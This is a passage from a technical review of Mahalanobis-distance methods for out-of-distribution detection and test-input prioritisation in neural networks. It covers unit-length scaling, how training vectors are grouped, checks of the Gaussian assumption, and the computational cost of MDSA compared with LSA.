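The same threshold of 0.001 gave mixed results on CIFAR-10, where it kept 71 of 128 neurons. AUROC rose from 65.28% to 72.49% for FGSM but fell from 54.47% to 46.32% for BIM-A. On the house-number dataset, a threshold of 0.1 removed 86 of 128 neurons without lowering AUROC by as much as three points on any attack. Many neurons therefore seem redundant, but no single threshold works everywhere. Kim and colleagues conclude that filtering can help MDSA but isn't required.

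Activations can also have low variance along some direction even when no single neuron has low variance. For example, if two neurons each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, neither falls below any of these thresholds. But the variance is only 0.01 along the direction in which one neuron rises and the other falls by the same amount.

Principal component analysis can filter directions instead. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* keeps the highest-variance directions that together explain a fixed share of the variance, and reconstructs each vector from those alone. Filtering all classes together improved many detectors on convolutional networks, while filtering by the directions of the predicted class worked better for fine-tuned vision transformers. This kind of filter could hurt detection with the Mahalanobis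 distance in particular, because Janiak and colleagues found a model whose low-variance directions contributed most to detection.

### Scaling vectors to unit length

The length of an activation vector is ‖x‖ = √(Σᵢ xᵢ²). If the vectors of a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, nearly all their lengths would be close to √(tr S + ‖m‖²), where tr S is the sum of the neurons' variances. Müller and Hein checked this on SwinV2-B, an accurate image classifier with 1,024 neurons in its penultimate layer, and found that the lengths varied far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution, both within classes and between them.

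To see why this disturbs the score, multiply x by a number α and expand the squared distance to a class mean m:

d(αx)² = α² xᵀS⁻¹x − 2α xᵀS⁻¹m + mᵀS⁻¹m

When α is large, the first term dominates, so a long vector gets a large distance almost regardless of its direction. When α is close to zero, only the last term remains, and it may be small for some class, so a short vector can look normal whatever it represents.

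For example, suppose a class has mean (2, 0) and a covariance matrix with variances of 1 and no correlation. A normal input with the unusually long vector (5, 1) has a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10. An OOD input with the short vector (0, 1) has a squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the detector scores it as more normal, even though its vector is at a right angle to the class mean.

Müller and Hein found the same effect in real networks. Lengthening the vectors of OOD images made the images easier to detect, and shortening them had the opposite effect. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept images of a single colour, which tend to produce small activations and therefore short vectors.

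Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its length:

x̂ = x / ‖x‖

The user does this to the training vectors before fitting and to each new vector before scoring it. In the example, the normal input becomes (0.98, 0.20) and the OOD input stays at (0, 1). If the class mean is now close to (1, 0), the OOD input is clearly farther from it, with a squared straight-line distance of about 2, compared with about 0.04 for the normal input.

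Müller and Hein tested this on 44 publicly available classifiers for ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, using five OOD datasets. It lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the 44 classifiers. These are the FPR95 values, in percent, for a few of them, including all three that got worse:

| Classifier | Original vectors | Unit length |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5 | 44.5 |
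| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L16, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

The first row is an outlier, but the average gain is still about 6.6 points without it, compared with 7.6 with it. On CIFAR-100, scaling lowered the average FPR95 of eight networks from 52.52% to 44.13%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with noise and other simple synthetic images on each of three ImageNet classifiers. The original score failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on the three classifiers, and the scaled score failed none.

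Two of the three classifiers that got worse are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a specific combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Müller and Hein point out that the lengths of these models' activation vectors are already roughly what a Gaussian distribution would produce, so scaling has little to correct. The contrast with SwinV2-B is clearest on NINCO, an OOD dataset whose images contain none of the ImageNet classes. On NINCO, scaling lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% but raised ViT-B16's from 31.3% to 35.7%.

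ResNet-50's results are harder to explain, because it got worse on average over the five datasets but improved on NINCO, from 69.9% to 61.0%. Scaling was also less reliable for the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The average FPR95 fell only from 41.8% to 38.9%, and three ResNets got worse by 8 to 13 points.

All these results use a tied covariance and the distance to the nearest class. MDSA gives each class its own covariance matrix, which can already account for a class whose vectors vary a lot in length. Scaling may therefore help MDSA less, and a tester should check that it helps before adopting it.

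### How a poor choice shows up

Kim and Yoo check a surprise score by plotting two accuracy curves. For the first, they sort the test inputs from least to most surprising and plot the network's accuracy on the first 100, the first 200, and so on. This curve should start high and fall. For the second, they start from the most surprising inputs, so the curve should start low and rise. If the two curves coincide, the score is unrelated to the network's errors. If they cross or swap places, at least some surprising inputs are easier for the network than familiar ones.

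Both failures occurred in question answering. With the BiDAF model, answers with high and low MDSA were equally accurate. With the DocQA model, answers with high LSA could be correct more often than answers with low LSA.

An AUROC near or below 50% is the equivalent warning for detection. Kim and colleagues found 15 AUROCs below 50% among 736 combinations of layer, score, classifier and attack. One of these was 37.96%, for LSA at the deepest layer of the digit classifier against the C&W attack. Reversing the sign of the score would raise this to 62.04%, but it would push the AUROC below 50% for the other attacks, where the score worked well.

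The neuron filter, rather than the layer, may have caused that failure. In the threshold experiment, LSA at the same layer scored 68.88% against C&W with all 128 neurons and 64.45% with 111, but only 33.64% with the 120 that the default threshold leaves. The network itself can also be the cause. Surprise scores did poorly on a model that rates film reviews on a five-point scale, but the model was right only 44.6% of the time, and Kim and Yoo suspect that it was undertrained or overfitted.

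Vector length is easier to check because it needs no OOD data. If scores on normal test inputs rise or fall steadily with ‖x‖, as they did for SwinV2-B, scaling is worth trying. The simplest way to check the layer is to change only the layer and test on more than one kind of unusual input, since the best layer varied with the attack. The final evaluation then needs fresh data, because the layer that scores best out of 44 on one validation set will do so partly by luck.

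## Choosing the reference groups and checking the Gaussian assumption

The distance d(x) compares an activation vector with one mean and one covariance matrix, so the user has to choose which training vectors to estimate them from. Researchers in both test adequacy and out-of-distribution detection then treat those vectors as roughly Gaussian. This assumption is often wrong for real networks, but the distance can still be useful in those cases.

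### Four ways to group the training vectors

The simplest choice is to fit one Gaussian to all the training vectors. This needs neither labels nor predictions, so it works for a network that predicts steering angles. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses a Gaussian fitted only to normal data to find anomalies. But for a classifier, a single Gaussian assumes that all the classes together form one ellipsoid, even though training has pushed them apart.

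MDSA assumes that each class is an ellipsoid with its own shape. The tied covariance of the OOD detector also assumes that these ellipsoids have the same shape, size and orientation and differ only in position. A fourth option, MMDSA, splits the training vectors into clusters and fits a mean and a covariance matrix to each. It assumes that each cluster is an ellipsoid but allows a class to consist of several clusters.

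In the running example, class A has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1), and class B has mean (6, 0) and covariance diag(1, 4). If the classes are equally large, the tied covariance is diag(2.5, 2.5). A single Gaussian for all the data has mean (3, 0) and covariance diag(11.5, 2.5), because the gap between the class means adds 9 to the variance along the first axis. For the last option, suppose that A really consists of two equal clusters centred at (−1.94, 0) and (1.94, 0), each with covariance diag(0.25, 1). Together they still have covariance diag(4, 1). The distances of P = (−4, 0) and Q = (0, 3) are then:

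| Reference group | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| All training vectors | 2.06 | 2.09 |
| Class A, own covariance | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Class A, tied covariance | 2.53 | 1.90 |
| Nearest cluster in A | 4.13 | 4.90 |

Tying the covariance reverses the ranking, as before, and the single Gaussian barely separates the two points. Using clusters matters even more at A's mean, (0, 0). With one Gaussian for A, this point has a distance of 0 and looks normal, but it lies in the gap between the clusters, about 3.9 from each. Smaller groups can follow the data more closely, but each has fewer vectors for estimating its covariance matrix.

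### From Gaussian classes to softmax

Lee and colleagues defend the tied covariance with a result from classical statistics. Suppose that the activation vectors of class c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m_c and tied covariance S, and that a share π_c of all inputs belongs to class c. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c for an input with activation vector x:

P(c | x) = π_c p(x | c) / Σⱼ πⱼ p(x | j)

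The logarithm of the numerator is

log π_c − ½ (x − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m_c) + constant

Expanding the square gives

log π_c − ½ xᵀS⁻¹x + m_cᵀS⁻¹x − ½ m_cᵀS⁻¹m_c + constant

The term ½ xᵀS⁻¹x is the same for every class, because all the classes share S. It therefore cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the sum over classes, and so does the constant. Now write w_c = S⁻¹m_c and b_c = log π_c − ½ m_cᵀS⁻¹m_c. What remains is

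P(c | x) = exp(w_cᵀx + b_c) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼᵀx + bⱼ)

If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the quadratic term in x cancels and the class posterior is a softmax of linear scores, which is the form a network's softmax last layer computes. With per-class covariances, the quadratic term ½ xᵀS_c⁻¹x differs between classes and does not cancel. The argument therefore supports the tied covariance but not MDSA's separate matrices.

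In the example with the tied covariance, w_A is (0, 0), w_B is (2.4, 0), and B's raw score minus A's is 2.4x₁ − 7.2. The classifier therefore switches from A to B at x₁ = 3, and the second activation, x₂, has no effect on its answer.

### Why softmax does not imply Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues conclude that the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow" class-conditional Gaussian distributions. They are right to hedge, because their derivation shows only that class-conditional Gaussian features with a shared covariance give a softmax posterior, and the converse does not follow.

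To see why, start from any softmax posterior P(c | x) and choose any density q(x) for the inputs as a whole. Let π_c be the average of P(c | x) under q, and define

p(x | c) = P(c | x) q(x) / π_c

Bayes' rule then gives the same softmax posterior. Since q can have almost any shape, a perfectly accurate softmax layer is compatible with many activation distributions, most of them far from Gaussian.

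In the running example, suppose x₁ keeps its Gaussian distribution, but x₂ is either −1.58 or 1.58 with equal probability in both classes, independently of x₁. The class means stay the same, and the tied covariance changes only by rounding. The softmax posterior doesn't change either, because x₂ still carries no information about the class. The score at A's mean is still 0, the most normal value possible, even though no input from either class can have that activation vector.

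In 2018, a NeurIPS reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper wrote that it was unclear whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable, and asked why every class should have the same covariance matrix. The reviewer also doubted that activations in earlier layers would be Gaussian, which matters because the full detector combines scores from many layers. After Lee and colleagues replied, the reviewer praised the method's simplicity and results but still wanted more analysis and clearer justifications.

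Lee and colleagues gave some experimental support for the Gaussian assumption by showing that their nearest-class rule was about as accurate as the softmax output on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. This is good evidence that the means and the tied covariance put the boundaries between classes in roughly the right places. We can't infer much from it about the shape of each class, because accuracy depends only on which mean is nearest. In the example with two possible values of x₂, the nearest-mean classifier is as accurate as any classifier can be, although the Gaussian model is badly wrong.

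Lee and colleagues also showed ten well-separated classes in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional drawing designed to keep neighbouring vectors together. But well-separated classes need not be Gaussian, and t-SNE distorts their shapes. Later work has sometimes overstated this evidence. For example, *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) cites Lee and colleagues as having empirically validated the Gaussian assumption.

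### Checking the squared distances

A direct way to check the Gaussian assumption is to compare the squared distances with a chi-square distribution. If x is Gaussian, the n terms in the eigenvector form of d(x)² are the squares of independent standard normal variables, so d(x)² follows the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, which has mean n and variance 2n.

For a layer of 128 neurons, squared distances should therefore average 128 with a standard deviation of √256 = 16. About 5% should exceed 155, and about 1% should exceed 168.

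A quantile plot compares the whole distribution with this prediction:

1. Fit the means and covariance matrices on the training data.
2. Take M held-out inputs from the same source, and compute each one's squared distance to its own labelled class.
3. Sort these distances. Pair the k-th smallest with the value below which a share (k − 0.5)/M of the chi-square distribution lies.
4. Plot the pairs. Gaussian vectors give points close to the diagonal. If the points rise above it at the right-hand end, the data have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution, meaning more vectors far from the mean.

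It is important to use held-out inputs. On the training vectors of a group with its own mean and covariance, the average squared distance is always exactly n:

(1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − m) = tr(S⁻¹S) = n

An average of 128 on the training data therefore doesn't show that the classes are Gaussian, although the spread and the tails can still reveal a poor fit. On held-out inputs, an average well above 128 could mean that the classes aren't Gaussian or just that the covariance estimate is poor.

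Step 2 uses the labelled class because the smallest distance over all classes only approximately follows a chi-square distribution. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives that distribution for one class and then applies it to the smallest distance. The smallest distance can't be larger than the distance to the correct class, so it will tend to be too small for the chi-square distribution where classes overlap.

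The plot can also reveal problems that don't show up in single neurons. Suppose each vector's deviation from its class mean is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random factor r, where r² has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Each neuron then looks almost Gaussian, with a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3.12, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. But r scales the deviations of all 128 neurons together, so the standard deviation of the squared distance rises from 16 to about 30.

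### Formal tests of normality

Mardia's test, a standard test for many variables at once, also starts from Mahalanobis geometry. *Testing error distribution by kernelized Stein discrepancy in multivariate time series models* (2020) gives its two statistics. With m_ij = (xᵢ − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xⱼ − m), they are

skewness = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ m_ij³

kurtosis = (1/N) Σᵢ m_ii²

Since m_ii is the squared Mahalanobis distance of vector i, the kurtosis is the average of m_ii² over all the vectors. For a large Gaussian sample of N vectors from n neurons, it should be close to n(n + 2), with variance 8n(n + 2)/N. For 128 neurons, n(n + 2) is 16,640.

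With 5,000 vectors, Mardia's test becomes extremely sensitive. The standard deviation of the kurtosis is only about 5, so a 0.1% shift in kurtosis is enough to reject normality, even though such a small shift is unlikely to affect how the score ranks inputs. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026), a paper on teaching a network new classes without storing old examples, avoids the test partly for this reason. It also notes that the test is calibrated for independent samples with a moderate number of dimensions.

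The test does not apply if a class has no more vectors than the layer has neurons, because the class's covariance matrix then has no inverse, as *Sub-dimensional Mardia measures of multivariate skewness and kurtosis* (2021) explains.

The Henze–Zirkler test standardises the vectors, estimates their density with small Gaussian bumps, as LSA does, and measures the squared difference between that estimate and the density expected under normality. According to *Tests for multivariate normality* (2020), it can detect any kind of departure from normality if the sample is large enough. With thousands of vectors, it will almost always show that the activations aren't exactly Gaussian. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an activation that can't be negative can't be exactly Gaussian. The size and kind of the departure are therefore more informative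 than whether the test rejects normality.

The Shapiro–Wilk test examines one variable at a time and is easier to run on a wide layer. Its statistic W is close to 1 for Gaussian data. But as the example with r shows, every neuron in a layer can pass such a test even when the layer's distances are far from those Gaussian data would give. In some distributions, every smaller set of variables is exactly Gaussian but the whole set is not.

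### Comparing the class covariances

The tied covariance also assumes that the classes have the same shape, which needs a separate check. Müller and Hein measure how much the variance of class c differs from the tied variance, averaged over all directions. If S_c is the class's own covariance, they compute

A = S^(−1/2) (S_c − S) S^(−1/2)

deviation = (2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (n(n + 2))

and average the result over the classes. The deviation is the mean squared relative difference in variance, so 0 means that the classes have identical covariances.

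In the running example, the diagonal entries of A are 0.6 and −0.6 for both classes, in one order or the other. The trace of A is 0, the trace of A² is 0.72, and the deviation is 1.44/8 = 0.18. Its square root is 0.42, so a class's variance typically differs from the tied variance by about 42%.

Müller and Hein computed this for three ImageNet classifiers, before and after scaling the activation vectors to unit length. The table pairs their results with the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets:

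| Classifier | Vectors | Deviation | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | Original | 0.26 | 41.6 |
| SwinV2-B | Unit length | 0.12 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B16 | Original | 0.24 | 39.8 |
| DeiT3-B16 | Unit length | 0.15 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B16, augreg | Original | 0.05 | 25.7 |
| ViT-B16, augreg | Unit length | 0.05 | 28.3 |

A deviation of 0.26 means that class variances typically differ from the tied variance by about 50%. Sampling error can't explain this, because with more than 1,000 training images per class, it would add only about 0.002 to the deviation for Gaussian classes. Even the transformer trained with augreg, where the typical difference is about 22%, doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption.

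Detection is generally better where the deviation is lower, which supports the idea that a better fit helps. However, the comparison covers only three classifiers, and scaling changes more than the covariances.

Unequal covariances also make the detector unfair to some classes. When Müller and Hein set the threshold to reject 5% of SwinV2-B's normal test images, the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. Scaling raised this to 728. If each class has 50 test images, rejecting 5% at random would draw from about 920 classes, well above both figures. Müller and Hein's ideal of 1,000 is therefore a little too strict.

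### What tests on real networks have found

Müller and Hein also drew quantile plots for single directions, after subtracting the class means. The activations of SwinV2-B and DeiT3 had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and scaling moved them closer to it. Those of the transformer trained with augreg were already close to Gaussian before scaling. These are the most convincing of the published checks described here, because they examine the activations the detector uses, on large networks.

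Earlier papers disagree about which layers have activations closest to Gaussian. *Igeood* (2022) reports Shapiro–Wilk tests on a DenseNet, run separately for each neuron and class and then averaged. The test statistic W was close to 1 in the earlier layers, which is consistent with a Gaussian distribution, but the Gaussian assumption sometimes failed in the last block. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) concludes instead that a Gaussian model is appropriate only at the penultimate layer.

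The two findings may not conflict. *Igeood* tests single neurons, which can appear Gaussian even when the whole vector is not, and its averages could hide individual neurons that fit badly. It also advises caution about its own test. The two papers also used different networks. Together they give little reason to trust a Gaussian model at any particular layer without checking.

The 2020 paper also illustrates unequal covariances, using a small network trained to tell apart the handwritten digits 0 to 3. The penultimate layer has only three neurons so that its activations can be plotted directly. The classes clearly had different shapes, so the paper gives each class its own covariance, as MDSA does. Using only three neurons may have exaggerated the differences, but plotting the activations directly avoids the distortions of t-SNE.

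*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) applies normality tests to a classifier's raw class scores instead. These scores are a linear function of the penultimate layer's activations, and any linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian. If the scores are not Gaussian within a class, the activations can't be exactly Gaussian either. Gaussian scores don't show that the activations are Gaussian, because ten scores leave out most of the information in a layer of 128 neurons.

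*Two-Way Is Better Than One* plots held-out vectors with t-SNE and draws ellipses one and two standard deviations wide around each class, instead of formally testing for normality. The plots can show whether classes stay compact and separate during training, but they are weak evidence of normality because the ellipses describe the t-SNE plot rather than the original vectors.

### Classes that collapse towards their means

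Other research, on what is called neural collapse, suggests that when training continues long after a network has stopped making errors on its training data, the activation vectors of each class tend to move closer to their class mean. The class means also become equally far apart, and classifying by the nearest mean comes to give the same result as using the last layer.

Collapse shrinks each class around its mean but does not make it Gaussian. If every deviation from a class mean in the running example shrinks tenfold, A's covariance becomes diag(0.04, 0.01), and the Mahalanobis distance of every A vector from A's mean does not change. A heavy-tailed class stays heavy-tailed, and a class with two clusters still has two. The distance from A's mean to B's mean under A's covariance, however, rises from 3 to 30. If the collapse were complete, the covariance would be zero and the Mahalanobis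 distance would be undefined.

Neural collapse gives another explanation for the accuracy that Lee and colleagues observed. If the last layer already behaves like a nearest-mean classifier, a classifier based on class means should match it whether or not the classes are Gaussian.

*MahaVar*, from May 2026, relies on a weaker form of collapse because complete collapse is rare in practice. It assumes that the vectors of each class lie inside a ball around the class mean, with a radius less than half the distance between means. No Gaussian distribution fits inside a ball, so the theory behind this Mahalanobis detector contradicts the usual Gaussian assumption. The theory also assumes that the means are equally spaced, which isn't always possible. Spacing 1,000 class means equally takes at least 999 dimensions, and the ViT-B transformer has only 768 neurons in its penultimate layer.

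### Classes with sub-groups

Compact classes may still contain several clusters, for example when photos show the same object from different angles. In *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers*, Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues (2023) point out that ordinary classifier training doesn't force a class's vectors to be Gaussian. At regular intervals during training, their method, MAPLE, finds classes whose examples the network often misclassifies and splits their vectors into clusters. The network then learns to treat the clusters as separate classes.

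Kim and Yoo used t-SNE to plot activation vectors from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and from S-LSTM, a model that labels names in text. Each image class formed one group, but the classes of names had visible sub-groups, so a vector near the centre of a sub-group could be far from the mean of its class. Kim and Yoo suggest that the sub-groups form because words are discrete and their meaning depends on context. The plots are only suggestive, since t-SNE can split a continuous cloud of points.

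Their solution, MMDSA, leaves the network alone and has four steps:

1. Split the training activation vectors into k clusters with the k-means algorithm, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre.
2. Repeat this for several values of k, and keep the value with the highest average silhouette index.
3. Compute a mean and a covariance matrix for each cluster.
4. Score a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster.

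The silhouette index measures how clearly a vector belongs to its cluster. Let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The index is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The index is 0.75 for a vector with a = 1 and b = 4, and 0 for one with a = b. It needs at least two clusters, so this step cannot show that one Gaussian is enough. K-means also tends to produce round clusters, so it may split a long, thin Gaussian class in two even though a single covariance matrix would describe the whole class well.

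MAPLE and MMDSA use different covariances as well. MMDSA gives each cluster its own, while MAPLE uses one tied matrix for all of them. Kim and Yoo also tried a density version, MLSA. It fits a mixture of Gaussians with weights wⱼ, means mⱼ and covariances Sⱼ, and takes the negative logarithm of the density:

MLSA(x) = −log Σⱼ wⱼ N(x; mⱼ, Sⱼ)

How much the clusters helped depended on the task:

- **Text classification.** The ordinary surprise scores already worked well on film reviews with two labels and on news articles, so there was little to fix.
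- **Labelling names.** The ordinary scores sometimes failed. MDSA did not separate easy from hard inputs for organisation names with a model called TENER. In many cases the multi-cluster scores did better, and MLSA corrected a reversed ranking for miscellaneous names with S-LSTM. DSA was also reliable, but it takes longer to compute.
- **Question answering.** MMDSA partly fixed MDSA's failure to separate easy from hard questions with the BiDAF model. MLSA did the same for LSA with DocQA. Neither solved the problem completely.

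These results come from comparing accuracy curves by eye, so they don't show how large the gains were. Kim and Yoo averaged five runs to reduce the effect of random clustering. Sub-groups seem to be a problem for some language tasks, but MMDSA is not a safe default because it performed worse than MDSA in Weiss and Tonella's later replication.

### A different explanation for the score

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubt that the Gaussian assumption explains the score's success. They call the tied covariance implausible and argue that the score works because of information that is not useful for classification. This information lies in directions where normal inputs vary little, so an unusual input can stand out.

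The running example with the tied covariance shows how this could happen. The classifier does not use x₂, so an input at (0, 10) gets the same softmax probability for class A as an input at (0, 0), more than 99.9%. The input at (0, 10) has a Mahalanobis distance of 6.3 from A, which reveals an abnormality that the classifier cannot detect.

The performance of the single-Gaussian version fits this explanation. It uses no class labels, so it should do badly if class structure is essential. Venkataramanan and colleagues report that it does well on far-OOD inputs and less well on near-OOD ones. This is probably because an unfamiliar kind of image moves the activations in directions where they vary little across the training images, while a new object that resembles a known one does not.

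Kamoi and Kobayashi are probably right about some networks, but not all. Janiak and colleagues found that detection relied mostly on low-variance directions in one large model, but needed only a few high-variance directions in others.

If a direction hardly affects the classification, movement along it is unlikely to cause an error. A score that depends mostly on such directions could therefore be good at detecting OOD inputs but poor at finding misclassified ones.

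### Good rankings from a false model

A score can rank inputs well even if the Gaussian model behind it is false. Sorting the inputs of one class by d(x) ranks them by how typical they are, as long as the class's density always falls as d(x) rises. This is true of the Gaussian distribution and of many distributions with much heavier tails. AUROC and APFD depend only on the order of the inputs, so in these cases they are the same whether the inputs are ranked by distance or by density.

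SwinV2-B's activations violate both the Gaussian assumption and the tied covariance, yet the unscaled detector accepts only 41.6% of OOD images at a setting where random guessing would accept 95%. The transformer trained with augreg comes close to satisfying both assumptions, but the detector still accepts 31.3% of the OOD images in NINCO. A good fit doesn't guarantee detection because the Gaussian model describes only the in-distribution inputs, and OOD inputs can still lie close to them.

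Janiak and colleagues predicted detection performance without measuring how Gaussian the activations were. They multiplied the number of directions in which the data vary locally by a measure of how steeply the within-class variances fall from largest to smallest, computing both from in-distribution data alone. Across the models they tested, lower products went with better detection. They also divided each vector by ‖x‖^β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 scales it to unit length. The best β varied a lot between models and datasets, so unit length is not always the best choice.

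Some violations of the Gaussian assumption spoil the ranking. If a class contains sub-groups, the empty region between them can look normal, and a tied covariance can make inputs from a widely spread class look abnormal. A tester who finds either problem has good reason to try another grouping and can check whether it ranks labelled held-out inputs better.

Heavy tails mainly cause trouble when the user converts a distance to a probability. In the example with the random factor r, the ranking within the class is still correct, but a cut-off set to reject 5% of normal inputs under the chi-square distribution would reject about 18%.

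## Estimating the mean and covariance reliably and fast

The examples so far took each class's mean and covariance matrix as given. In practice the user has to estimate them from the training data, which can take hours or go badly wrong. MDSA scores new inputs much faster than LSA, but it needs the same matrix inverse and can fail on the same data. Testers nevertheless often recommend it for both speed and reliability. According to dnn-tip's *Surprise Adequacy*, a documentation page for the testing library that Weiss and Tonella released, MDSA is faster than LSA and, unlike the density estimate behind LSA, numerically stable.

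### What each score has to compute

As before, n is the number of neurons in the chosen layer, and N is the number of training vectors behind a score. All three surprise scores start by running the network once on every training input. After that, the approximate number of operations is:

| Score | Fitting | Scoring one input | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | N·n² + n³ | N·n + n² | N·n |
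| DSA | None | N·n | N·n |
| MDSA | N·n² + n³ | n² | n² |

Each training vector contributes n² products to the covariance matrix, and inverting the matrix takes about n³ operations. To score an input, MDSA multiplies the input's activation vector by one n × n matrix instead of comparing it with all N training vectors. This reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of roughly N/n. With 5,000 training vectors in a class and 128 neurons, MDSA needs 16,384 multiplications instead of 640,000.

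In 2023 Kim and colleagues gave nearly the same fitting time, but with n^2.373 for the fastest known inversion algorithm. They argue that inversion dominates because a layer usually has far more neurons than there are training inputs. But in their own experiments, the four image classifiers whose layer widths they report have layers of 64 or 128 neurons and training sets of at least 50,000 images. Inversion would dominate only if n^0.373 were larger than N, which for 50,000 images would require about four trillion neurons. If neurons did outnumber training inputs, the covariance matrix would have no inverse.

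Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. Weiss and Tonella calculate the worst-case memory use of a fast parallel version of DSA for a layer of 1,600 neurons and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. With eight threads that each process 32 inputs at once, DSA could need 98.3 GB. At the same precision, an MDSA matrix for that layer takes about 10 MB per class.

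### How much time MDSA saves

In their 2020 road-scene study, Kim and colleagues fitted LSA and MDSA to 10,000 activation vectors per class. MDSA then scored 54,980 pixels per second, 221 times as many as LSA's 249. At those rates, scoring all 172,032 pixels of one image would take about three seconds with MDSA and 11.5 minutes with LSA. The two methods ranked the inputs almost identically, with a Spearman's rank correlation (1 means the same order) above 0.98 for every class.

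The gains in the 2023 article vary much more. These are the times in seconds on the full training sets:

| Dataset or network | LSA | DSA | MDSA | LSA time ÷ MDSA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84 | 494 | 8 | 11 |
| House numbers | 325 | 1,805 | 16 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89 | 432 | 26 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27 | 333 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Dave-2 (steering angles) | 68 | – | 0.08 | 850 |
| ImageNet | 16,276 | – | 15,304 | 1.06 |

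MDSA saves little time on CIFAR-100 because LSA is already fast there. Each class has only about 500 training vectors, so LSA has few comparisons to make, while MDSA has to fit 100 covariance matrices. The Dave-2 figure probably overstates MDSA's speed advantage. Its 0.08 seconds is too short to run a network on 101,396 training images, so it almost certainly excludes that step.

The ImageNet times include running the network on the training images, which Kim and colleagues say accounts for 67% of the LSA total and 72% of the MDSA total, or about 11,000 seconds each. That leaves roughly 5,400 seconds for LSA and 4,300 for MDSA. A tester who scores one test set and then retrains the network therefore saves very little time by choosing MDSA. The saving is much larger for someone who keeps the fitted matrices and continually scores new inputs.

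A wide layer also reduces the gain. On MNIST, with 1,600 neurons and about 6,000 training images per class, N/n is only 3.75. Weiss and Tonella measured 152 seconds there for LSA, 1,060 for DSA and 60 for MDSA. On CIFAR-10 they measured 135 seconds for LSA and 128 for MDSA, but they warn that these times are not comparable because they ran the experiments in parallel. Scores based on the softmax output took about one second on MNIST and were also better at finding errors.

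The implementation affects speed as much as the choice of score does. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original LSA and DSA code to process inputs in batches, use several processor cores, and get the prediction and the activations from a single run of the network. The scores stayed the same, but evaluation took up to 97% less time. The largest speed-up, about 33-fold, exceeds the difference in speed between LSA and MDSA for every image classifier in the table.

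MDSA is also a less exact substitute for LSA than it appeared to be in the road-scene study. Rank correlations between the two, reported in 2023, were 0.94 on both house numbers and CIFAR-100, but 0.73 on Dave-2 and 0.67 on MNIST. Kim and colleagues still recommend MDSA for general use because it takes the least computation.

### Fitting to a sample

If running the network takes most of the time, the obvious way to speed up the estimate is to use fewer training images. Weiss and colleagues proposed this for LSA and DSA because they expected each additional training input to improve the score less than the one before. They describe sampling at random, taking the least surprising inputs first, and skipping inputs nearly identical to ones already chosen. Only random sampling makes sense for MDSA. Keeping the least surprising inputs would make the covariance too small, and skipping near-duplicates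 would remove points from the dense centre of the distribution, making the covariance too large.

Kim and colleagues tried random samples of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the training data, repeating each 20 times, and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full set. A 10% sample cut the MDSA run on ImageNet from over four hours to 27 minutes. On the smaller datasets, it made DSA about 9 to 13 times faster but MDSA at most 2.5 times faster, because there was less time to save with MDSA.

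For five of the seven networks, the 10% sample hardly affected MDSA, with rank correlations between 0.98 and 1.00. The correlation was 0.75 on ImageNet and 0.64 on CIFAR-100, and LSA failed on both. According to a note under the article's main table of sampling results, every correlation is above 0.80, but the table lists 0.64 for MDSA and "nan" (not a number) for LSA on CIFAR-100. The article's conclusion that 10% of the training data is enough therefore holds only for some networks.

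These correlations measure agreement with the full-data ranking, which is not necessarily the most useful one. A 70% sample also contains most of the full set's vectors, so the two rankings should mostly agree. But a correlation of 0.64 is low enough to suggest a problem, which the size of the classes explains.

### Why MDSA can fail where LSA crashes

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. A 10% sample leaves about 50 per class, and the chosen layer has 64 neurons. (The exact number varies, because MDSA groups the training images by predicted class.)

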